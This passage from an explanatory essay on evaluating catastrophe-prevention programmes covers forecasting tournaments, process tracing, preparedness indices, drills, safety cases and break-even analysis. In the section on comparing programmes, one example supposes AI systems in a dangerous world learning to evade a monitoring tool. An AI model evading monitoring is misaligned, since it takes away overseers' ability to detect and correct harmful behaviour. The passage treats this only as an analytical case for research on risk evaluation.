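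Some participants blamed the format, describing anonymous teams of about a dozen people, hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week. Selection may also have contributed to the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

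The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. Wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test this.

### Whether good short-term forecasters agree about 2100

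By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, so the institute could check whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it reports correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-term risks, none statistically significant.

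This was a weak test. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, so there was little difference in skill between the groups that could correlate with anything. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such formulas work well. The lack of a correlation leaves us without a reason to prefer either group's estimate, but it doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-term risks.

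The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

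The two groups' disagreement about extinction is only partly about how fast AI will improve, so being more accurate about AI progress would not necessarily make the experts more likely to be right about extinction. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) Even when both groups assumed the same progress, their estimates differed by a factor of six, compared with nine before.

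The near-term questions were also poorly suited to settling the dispute. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, points out that on many of them, people who were very worried about extinction expected the same results as people who weren't.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate to look for better questions. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and produced 75 candidate questions.

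Even an excellent question would settle less than one might hope. Suppose both sides agree that some warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030 if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 5% chance if it isn't. The worried group should then expect the sign with probability 14%, and the sceptics with probability 5.1%:

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14 \qquad\qquad 0.0012 \times 0.5 + 0.9988 \times 0.05 \approx 0.051$$

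If the sign appears, it favours the worried group's starting estimate over the sceptics' by 2.8 to 1, while its absence favours the sceptics' by 1.1 to 1. Both groups should also raise their odds of catastrophe tenfold if it appears. The worried group would move from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%, so they would still disagree widely.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

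Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI. The first is to use past cases, but they think AI has no suitable reference class. The second is to calculate from a theory, as scientists can for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or how governments will respond to it. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which others might accept if the forecaster has a good track record.

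They illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, so when the true probability is one in a million, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high. The questions F and G answer have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would we have to score to be 95% sure that F scores better than G?

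G makes mistakes on only 1% of the questions, and each mistake costs little. If we write $\varepsilon$ for G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage per question is

$$\text{Logarithmic score: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4} \approx 0.000025 \qquad\qquad \text{Brier score: } \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3} \approx 0.0000003$$

Luck makes individual scores vary by far more than F's advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate the variance at about 0.1, so the average of $N$ scores has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, which must be well below F's advantage for us to detect it. $N$ must therefore grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^4$ for the logarithmic score, which gives about a hundred million forecasts, and to $1/\varepsilon^6$ for the Brier score, which gives about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates very small risks.

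That conclusion is too strong, because the example makes detection harder than necessary. F and G answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from events on which they would have agreed. If both answered the same questions, that noise would cancel, and by a similar calculation, detecting the difference with the logarithmic score would take about 100,000 questions. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, because G would expect ten of those events to happen and only about five would.

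A tournament could ask 1,000 questions about unlikely events such as bank failures, coups and rare side effects, but the number needed rises as the floor falls. A floor of 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions, and one of 1 in a million would take ten million. The lack of similar cases is a more serious problem than the number of questions, because a good record on bank failures wouldn't show that a forecaster understands extinction.

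Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are biased upwards. People who believe AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. An unsure forecaster also has an incentive to report the average of the plausible values, and a few high values can dominate that average. Someone who thinks one in a million and 2% are equally likely to be right should report about 1%. The average is the right number for calculating averted burden, since expected harm depends on it, though Narayanan and Kapoor see this effect as a distortion.

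Their main concern is political. They argue that a government that restricts what people may build owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. They don't object to private organisations using such forecasts. This part of the argument has less force for a foundation choosing which safety research to fund, because it doesn't have to persuade every citizen, but the foundation would still have to decide whether to use 3% or 0.38%.

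### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction against the outcome, so the tournament scored its long-range forecasts against other people's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good track records into two separate teams and paying each person based on how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

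Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can match her only by doing it too. According to *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on.

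Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would resolve within weeks, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. Lower error scores are better, and the median was −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the third. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast instead of its midpoint, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid for matching (−0.61 against −0.51).

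In August 2020, two teams of superforecasters and other proven forecasters used the method to predict American COVID-19 deaths under 13 different policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies by lives saved in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. They were less accurate about the total. They expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 without new policies, and the United States reported just under 379,000.

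Agreement can coexist with a large error because the teams may share the error. If $\theta$ is the truth, we can write a forecaster's best guess as

$$x_i = \theta + b + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is that person's own mistake and $b$ is a mistake everyone makes. Taking the median of many people removes most of $e_i$ but leaves $b$ untouched, and two teams will match closely however large $b$ is. Karger and colleagues' mathematical case for the method assumes that $b$ is zero. For next month's oil price that may be nearly true. For extinction from AI, where forecasters read the same few essays and surveys, there is much less reason to believe it.

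Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method works only if extra effort brings people closer to the truth, which is doubtful when there is little evidence to find. Forecasters in the next tournament might also start from one of the published medians (3% or 0.38%) and adjust it slightly, so their estimates would converge without anyone having learned anything.

Tournament participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. If people with this skill are also more accurate, as they seem to be on short-range questions, we should lean towards the lower estimates. But superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members had often discussed forecasts together, which makes the result hard to interpret.

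### Why people still ask for numbers

A common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people, and a government values each life at $1 million. The programme is worth its cost if

$$\frac{p}{2} \times 8 \times 10^{15} > 10^9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{1}{4{,}000{,}000}$$

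A government that accepts these figures and turns the programme down is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 4 million. Stating that number would at least let others challenge it, but wouldn't make it better founded. The calculation also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor are uneasy, since almost any guess will justify the spending when so many lives are at stake.

They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair objection to their confidence about restrictions, but it doesn't make the forecasts more reliable.

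Beard and colleagues defend expert judgement for a different reason, arguing that a well-organised process can reveal why people believe what they do. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, people with extreme views have to justify them, and everyone may revise their answers. In a newer version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts argue directly, then give their final estimates anonymously, with no pressure to agree.

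One of their examples shows how careful questioning can draw out the reasoning behind a forecast. The researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease experts how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people, and many said it could not happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be that deadly and asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not. Only one expert still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health responses would always be sufficient. Others can test that claim against past epidemics, which they couldn't do with an unexplained estimate of zero.

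Beard and colleagues rate these structured methods above surveys and individual opinions for rigour and handling uncertainty, and in 2020 they singled out AI as a subject that needed them. The tournament two years later had much of what they asked for, including several stages, written reasons and chances to revise. The estimates still did not converge, so we can't rely on such methods to produce an agreed number. But the tournament left a detailed record of why people disagreed, which researchers can use to look for evidence.

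### Forecasting the effect of a measure

Even a reliable probability of extinction would not show how much a particular measure reduces it. Karger and colleagues warn that estimating a measure's effect by comparing two conditional forecasts, such as deaths if the government requires masks and deaths if it doesn't, can be badly misleading, because governments are more likely to act when things are going badly.

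Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely. Without masks they would kill 400,000 and 200,000 people, and a mask rule cuts deaths by 10% in either case. The government introduces the rule in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. A perfect forecaster would then give

$$\text{With the rule: } 0.8 \times 360{,}000 + 0.2 \times 180{,}000 = 324{,}000$$

$$\text{Without the rule: } 0.2 \times 400{,}000 + 0.8 \times 200{,}000 = 240{,}000$$

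The rule appears to increase deaths by 84,000, although on average it reduces them by 30,000. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to assume that the government adopts the measure immediately and everything else stays the same. They then compare the answer with a baseline forecast.

Later research supports some of the forecasters' rankings for COVID-19. They ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from the bottom, and a study of 114 European regions also found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. They expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single measure, but several studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. These comparisons are loose because governments' actual policies differed from those in the questions.

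For AI, even the baseline is hard to define. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but a world in which nobody tries to make AI safe is hard to imagine, since companies need controllable systems to sell them. A useful question would therefore be about one specific addition to what companies already do, such as requiring outside testers to approve each new model before release. If AI experts and superforecasters agreed that this would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, the reduction would be 0.3 percentage points based on the experts' median and 0.038 based on the superforecasters'.

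In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose using reciprocal scoring to judge how much different measures would reduce risk. Morris describes a similar plan for tournaments in which each of two teams predicts how the other will rank a list of policies. Both proposals would reward agreement, so two teams that shared a mistaken belief about what works would not be penalized for it.

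Organisers could partly guard against this by first testing the forecasters on measures that researchers are about to try out. Before the phishing experiment at the healthcare organisation, for example, security specialists could have predicted how much the training would reduce the number of employees who fell for the emails. Cooke's method could then give the specialists who predicted best more weight when they judge safeguards that no one can test in a trial. Their record of estimating what a safeguard does would be more relevant to an evaluator than a record of predicting elections.

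## Judging prevention by intermediate results

Research meant to prevent a catastrophe usually changes something visible long before the catastrophe could happen, such as a laboratory's equipment or the rules its staff follow. A measurable change that should reduce harm is called an intermediate result. People who evaluate foreign aid and social programmes often have to work with such results, because they can't find a comparison group or the final outcome is years away. The methods they have developed for finding out how much a programme contributed can also be used on research into safeguards.

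### From a research finding to a lower risk

Theory-based evaluation begins with a theory of change, which sets out the steps from a programme's activities to its intended result and the conditions each step depends on. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* advises evaluators to test the links between the steps, because a programme can deliver everything it promised without having the intended effect. The table applies this approach to an invented research programme on laboratory safety, which recommends weekly tests for staff who handle dangerous viruses.

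| Step | What it depends on | How an evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find that weekly tests would catch most infected staff | The study is sound | Repeat the study |
| Laboratories introduce the tests | They would not have done so anyway | Records of the decision |
| The tests catch infected staff | Staff attend, and the tests work on this virus | Test results, planted samples |
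| Fewer infections spread outside | Staff isolate before they infect anyone | Contact tracing, if there are enough cases |
| The risk of a pandemic falls | The tests prevent the kind of escape that would start one | No direct check |

Contribution analysis, which John Mayne developed to assess Canadian public programmes, is a procedure for testing such a chain. The evaluator writes down the theory, collects the existing evidence, looks for the weakest links, gathers new evidence on them and revises the theory. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* gives four conditions for concluding that a programme made a difference: the theory is plausible, the programme carried out its planned activities, the expected results followed, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences.

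Showing that a programme contributed to a result is different from working out its share of the credit. In Befani and Mayne's hypothetical example, a programme trains teachers to support girls better, and the girls' test scores rise. A local garment factory has also closed, so girls who used to work there have time to study. If part of the improvement required both the training and the extra time, evaluators can't sensibly divide that part between the training and the closure. The factor $s$ in the averted-burden formula has the same problem. Contribution analysis avoids it because evaluators only have to judge whether the programme was an essential part of what happened.

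### Rating a piece of evidence

Evaluators can use process tracing to decide which evidence to look for, by working out what traces each possible explanation would have left. The method comes from the study of historical events, where there is also only one case.

Itad (2018), an evaluation consultancy, gives an example involving CDC, a development investor owned by the British government (not the American health agency). CDC put money into a new African forestry fund in 2010, and other investors followed. The claim is that CDC's involvement made forestry look less risky to them. The evaluators start with a 50% belief in this. Suppose they then find that the other investors had put little money into forestry before. They judge that they had a 95% chance of finding this if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, because the investors might have joined for some other reason. Their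 belief rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} = 61\%$$

If the investors had already been putting large sums into forestry, the belief would have fallen to 11%. This is a hoop test, which greatly weakens a claim that fails it but adds little support to one that passes. Finding a smoking gun strongly supports a claim, but not finding one is only weak evidence against it. The table compares both with a "straw in the wind", which is weak evidence either way. The probabilities in the first row are Itad's, and the others are illustrative.

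| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little earlier investment in forestry (hoop test) | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Minutes in which an investor credits CDC with lowering the risk (smoking gun) | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| An investor tells an interviewer that CDC was an influence (straw in the wind) | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |

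Ten interviews like the one in the last row would raise the belief to 82% if they were independent. But if all ten investors hope to work with CDC again, they may exaggerate for the same reason, and the ten interviews then provide little more evidence than one. Itad therefore advises evaluators to look for the most informative evidence instead of the largest amount.

An evaluator who wants to conclude that a programme succeeded can also choose probabilities that favour that conclusion. EBA (2021), the Swedish government's expert group on aid, warns that evaluators often look only for evidence that strengthens their preferred explanation or weakens its rivals. Writing down both probabilities before collecting the evidence makes this harder and gives critics specific numbers to dispute.

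### The link that nobody can observe

For the laboratory programme, these methods could establish that the tests exist, that they detect infections in staff, and that laboratories introduced them because of the research. This evidence is useful because many research programmes never achieve these results.

The methods become weaker further along the causal chain. Befani and Mayne note that evidence pointing to one programme alone may exist only for its nearest effects. An evaluator can learn from minutes why a laboratory introduced weekly tests, but there is no similar record of why a pandemic didn't start. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires evaluators to have observed the final outcome before they claim a contribution. If the catastrophe has never happened, the final outcome is another year without it, which we would probably have had without the programme. The evaluator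 therefore has to assess an earlier step and assume that the later ones follow.

That assumption can matter more than everything the evaluator has checked. Suppose process tracing raises the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 95% that the research led to the weekly tests. The expected harm averted by the research then rises by a factor of 1.9. By comparison, the two estimates of pandemic risk in the bird flu dispute differed by a factor of more than ten million. According to the UK government's evaluation guide, the *Magenta Book*, theory-based methods can confirm that a programme had an effect in the intended direction but can't give a precise estimate of the effect's size.

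### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

COVID-19 gave researchers a rare chance to test the last link. In October 2019, two American research organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which uses 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well prepared they are for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5, and the average was 40.2. The first reports of COVID-19 came about two months later.

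Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores on both measures with their COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher Global Health Security index scores tended to have more deaths, not fewer, though the correlation was weak (0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with deaths was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that countries undergo through the World Health Organization. The two measures correlated strongly with each other (0.82), but that is not evidence that either predicts deaths.

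When Haider and colleagues analyzed several factors together, age significantly predicted deaths, but neither measure did. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached a similar conclusion about the mostly rich countries of the OECD. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle*, a later study, reports that the index failed most of the published tests.

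Unrecorded deaths could explain much of this. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 1,000 people per million and records 90% of the deaths, while a poorly prepared one loses 1,200 and records 40%. The official figures are 900 and 480, so the well-prepared country appears to have done almost twice as badly. Age can distort the comparison further, because COVID-19 killed mostly older people and rich countries have older populations. If the well-prepared country would have lost only 500 per million with the other country's mix of ages, the fair comparison is 500 against 1,200.

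*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* made both corrections. It compared countries 300 days after their first reported case and controlled for pre-pandemic income.

| Death rate used | Difference for every 10 extra points on the index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for unrecorded deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
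| Corrected for unrecorded deaths and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The timing of the comparison also matters. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with deaths in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (−0.55). One possible reason is that the early figures depended heavily on where the virus arrived first, while a country's ability to treat patients and distribute vaccines took longer to affect them.

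The corrected studies are more convincing than the early ones, because missing deaths and differences in age would distort any such comparison. But the evidence that preparedness helped is still modest. The last range in the table extends to no difference, and prepared countries may have had other advantages that income doesn't capture. If the 10% figure is accurate, a country with the American score should have had about 37% fewer deaths than an otherwise similar country with an average score. But the United States had one of the highest death rates of any rich country, so an index that is useful on average can still be badly wrong about one country.

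Researchers needed outcomes from many countries, and several corrections, to find even the direction of this relationship. Someone who builds an index of preparedness for an extinction-level disaster will have no outcomes to compare it with.

### Drills, planted faults and red teams

Testers can find out whether a safeguard works by deliberately challenging it. In a drill, people rehearse their response to an emergency. Testers can also plant a known fault to see whether a safeguard catches it, as researchers now do with AI models, or form a red team to play the attacker. The simulated phishing emails in the healthcare experiment were a test of this kind.

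Testing a safeguard can reveal weaknesses even when no disaster has occurred. In 2015 the public learned that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody had hijacked an airliner in the United States since 2001, but the checkpoints evidently deserved less credit for this than passengers might have thought.

Drills can also lower the 3.9% ceiling on the yearly risk of nuclear war, which near misses alone leave unchanged. Suppose there were 20 near misses in the 77 years since 1949, and the last safeguard held in all of them and also passed 180 drills. It has now passed 200 tests, so by the rule of three its failure rate is at most 3/200, and the ceiling becomes

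$$\frac{20}{77} \times \frac{3}{200} = 0.39\%\text{ a year}$$

This is a tenth of the earlier ceiling. But the calculation counts a drill as equal to a real emergency. Although that is reasonable when the drill tests a generator, it is doubtful when the drill tests a president, because someone who stays calm in a simulated nuclear crisis knows that no missiles are coming.

Using planted errors to estimate how many genuine ones remain requires a similar assumption. Suppose a software team hides 20 errors in a program, and reviewers find 16 of them along with 40 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found 80% of both, so there were 50 genuine errors and 10 remain. If genuine errors are only half as easy to find, the reviewers have found 40% of the genuine errors and 60 remain. The second possibility is a serious concern because people can plant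 only the kinds of error they have thought of.

Repeating a test doesn't make it more realistic. Imagine a safeguard that has passed 300 drills, so that its failure rate in emergencies like the drill is at most 1%. If one real emergency in five is of a different kind, and the safeguard fails in half of those, its overall failure rate could be

$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 10.8\%$$

Passing 3,000 drills would lower this only to 10.1%. The organisers would probably learn more from one drill that imitates the other kind of emergency.

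Britain's experience before COVID-19 shows both the value of drills and this limit. In October 2016, officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. This was a better warning than the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United Kingdom second in the world three years later. But the exercise simulated influenza that was already widespread, so it gave officials little practice in containing a new disease through mass testing or lockdowns.

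### Finding the weakest step in a safety case

Evidence about separate safeguards still has to support a conclusion about the whole system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), industries including car-making, healthcare and high-rise building use safety cases, and AI developers have begun to adopt them.

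The laboratory with weekly tests might use four claims to argue that its work is acceptably safe. The percentages are invented examples of how confident an evaluator might be in each claim.

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Staff report every exposure they notice | 95% |
| Weekly tests catch the infections that staff don't notice, before they spread | 60% |
| Infected staff isolate successfully | 98% |
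| The virus has no other way out of the building | 99% |

If the argument needs all four claims and they are independent, multiplying the percentages gives 55% confidence in the argument. The evaluator doesn't have to assume independence, though. All four can't be more likely to hold than the least certain of them, and the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts:

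$$1 - (0.05 + 0.40 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 52\% \;\leq\; P(\text{all four hold}) \;\leq\; 60\%$$

Even with perfect evidence for the other three claims, the evaluator would have only 60% confidence overall. Raising confidence in the weekly tests to 80% would bring overall confidence to between 72% and 80%, so further research on those tests would help most.

In a real safety case, nobody supplies the percentages, but an evaluator can still look for the weakest step by asking, as in process tracing, how likely the evidence for each claim would be if the claim were false. For example, a record of no reported exposures only weakly supports the first claim, because staff who hide exposures would produce the same record. An independent critic can also try to describe how the virus could escape even if every safeguard worked as promised.

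The evaluator can then remove a safeguard from the argument and see whether the conclusion still holds. If the laboratory could make an equally good case without weekly tests, the research behind them probably averts little harm there. If the conclusion no longer holds, the tests matter to the argument, but how much harm they avert still depends on how dangerous the laboratory would be without them.

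A completed safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked hard for problems. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As a result, they didn't look closely for ways a disaster could happen.

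*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. It proposes templates that developers can reuse and update as a system changes. In a comparative argument, one of the types it lists, a developer might argue that a new system is no more dangerous than one already in use. The weakest step could be the assumption that both systems would behave alike in situations where the new one is more capable, and a template can't supply evidence for that.

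### When people aim for the indicator

An indicator can become less reliable once money or reputation depends on it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators' test measurements were precise but almost useless for judging how much the cars polluted in normal use.

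An indicator can lose its meaning even if nobody cheats. Suppose a government wants to raise its score on the Global Health Security Index by ten points, and publishes plans because that is cheaper than training laboratory staff. The countries that scored ten points higher in 2019 may also have had experienced officials and well-run hospitals, which a new plan doesn't provide. The 10% lower death rate associated with their scores is therefore a poor estimate of what the government would gain.

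Unannounced tests by outsiders make this kind of preparation harder. If a laboratory catches 95% of planted samples when staff expect them and 70% when they don't, the lower figure is probably closer to how it would handle a real infection. Evaluators can also keep some tests secret and change them regularly. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads, but a safeguard against extinction has no ordinary use in which to check it, so its evaluators have to make the tests varied and realistic enough to catch such problems before a catastrophe.

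Research funders create similar incentives when they reward intermediate results. If a foundation pays for every safeguard that laboratories adopt, researchers have a reason to design cheap and convenient safeguards, whether or not these reduce the largest risks. The foundation could pay more for improving the weakest step in a safety case, as long as someone other than the researchers identifies that step.

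## Comparing programmes without a trusted probability

A funder who knows which safeguards work still has to choose between them, usually without a probability of catastrophe that anyone trusts. Break-even analysis gets around the missing number by reversing the calculation. Instead of estimating how far a programme lowers the risk, the evaluator works out the smallest reduction that would justify the cost:

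$$\Delta p_{\min} = \frac{C}{L}$$

Here $C$ is the programme's cost and $L$ is the loss if the disaster happens. The evaluator then asks whether the programme could plausibly perform that well.

### The smallest reduction worth paying for

Suppose a $1 billion programme protects against an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. The programme pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least one percentage point. Some programmes would clearly fail this test.

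LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, applied break-even analysis to a proposed American rule on the documents people must show at land borders. An insurance model covering dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets estimated expected terrorism losses at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would have to cut those losses by 7% to 13% to cover its cost. If expected losses were half as large, the required reduction would double to 14% to 26%. The method therefore still needs a risk estimate, because the required percentage depends on the size of the risk. LaTourrette and Willis also warn that break-even analysis doesn't predict whether a rule will achieve the required reduction.

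Suppose the $1 billion programme protects against a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people, and we value each life at $10 million. The loss would be $50 quadrillion, so the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by just 2 in 100 million. Almost any programme could plausibly do that, so the test is useless for ranking them. A programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 is worth $5 trillion, and one that lowers it by 1 in 10 million is worth $5 billion. Both pass, though the first is a thousand times better. An evaluator also couldn't distinguish a programme that lowers the risk by 2 in 100 million from one that raises it by the same amount, perhaps by making developers overconfident.

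The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has recommended break-even analysis when regulators can't estimate a benefit but can set an upper or lower limit on it. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replies that the limits may be no more reliable than the estimate would have been. Officials tend to dismiss unlikely disasters too early. Farber's examples include the failure to foresee that terrorists would fly airliners into buildings or that a tsunami would cause a reactor meltdown. This problem is much worse when the threshold is 2 in 100 million, because nobody can set limits that precisely.

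### When the unknown probability cancels

Ranking programmes requires an estimate of what each one achieves. Let $p$ be the probability of the catastrophe and $f$ the fraction of that risk a programme removes, so that its expected benefit is $p \times f \times L$. If two programmes address the same catastrophe, we can compare their benefits per dollar:

$$\frac{p f_1 L / C_1}{p f_2 L / C_2} = \frac{f_1/C_1}{f_2/C_2}$$

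Both $p$ and $L$ cancel out of the comparison. Suppose one programme costs $1 billion and removes 2% of the risk, while another costs $2 billion and removes 3%. The first removes a third more risk per dollar, whether the chance of catastrophe is 3% or 0.38% (the two medians from the forecasting tournament).

An error in $f$, the fraction of the risk a programme removes, doesn't cancel when programmes are compared. If the first programme actually removes only 1% of the risk, the second is 50% more cost-effective. For this kind of choice, the lack of a base rate matters less than the lack of evidence on how well each programme works, and a funder would usually learn more from testing the safeguards than from commissioning another forecast.

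Cancelling $p$ doesn't show whether either programme is worth funding, or how either compares with malaria nets. And $p$ doesn't cancel when the programmes address different catastrophes, since each catastrophe has its own $p$.

A less obvious failure occurs when $f$ depends on how dangerous the world is. Suppose AI systems are either fairly manageable, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or very dangerous, with a 50% chance. A monitoring tool removes 40% of the risk in the manageable world but none in the dangerous one, where systems learn to evade it. A second programme costs the same and removes 10% of the risk in both. If the overall risk $p$ is 3%, the manageable world is about 96% likely and monitoring is better. If $p$ is 5%, the second programme is better. The ranking switches at about 3.8%, so the funder still needs to know $p$.

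At an overall risk of 3.8%, monitoring and the second programme avert exactly the same expected harm, because monitoring fails in the world where most of the catastrophes happen. Averaging makes this easy to miss, since monitoring removes 38% of the risk on average across the two worlds, nearly four times as much as the second programme.

The value of a programme also depends on what else is in place. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give an example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25.

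In that example, each measure removes half of whatever risk remains, so $p$ still cancels. But when two programmes do the same job, the second removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. A second network sampling the same wastewater would find little that the first had missed, so a funder who used the first network's $f$ for both would overvalue the second.

### The case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley also address how much to spend in total, which cancellation leaves open. They argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it counts only benefits to its own citizens. They estimate that a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost under $400 billion and lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

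Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package would lower each American's chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected lives. Shulman and Thornley value each at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, then discount the total by 7% a year for ten years:

$$\frac{181{,}500 \times \$7\text{ million}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646\text{ billion}$$

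The benefit exceeds the cost, and by their own less cautious assumptions it is over 20 times the cost.

To break even at a cost of $400 billion, the package must lower the risk by about 0.062 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. This is some 31,000 times the earlier threshold of 2 in 100 million, because the package costs 400 times as much and Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, at a lower value and with a discount. A programme could fail to meet this threshold. Shulman and Thornley put the risk over the decade at about 1.85%, so the package would have to remove about 3% of it. If the risk were only 0.1%, the package would have to remove 62%.

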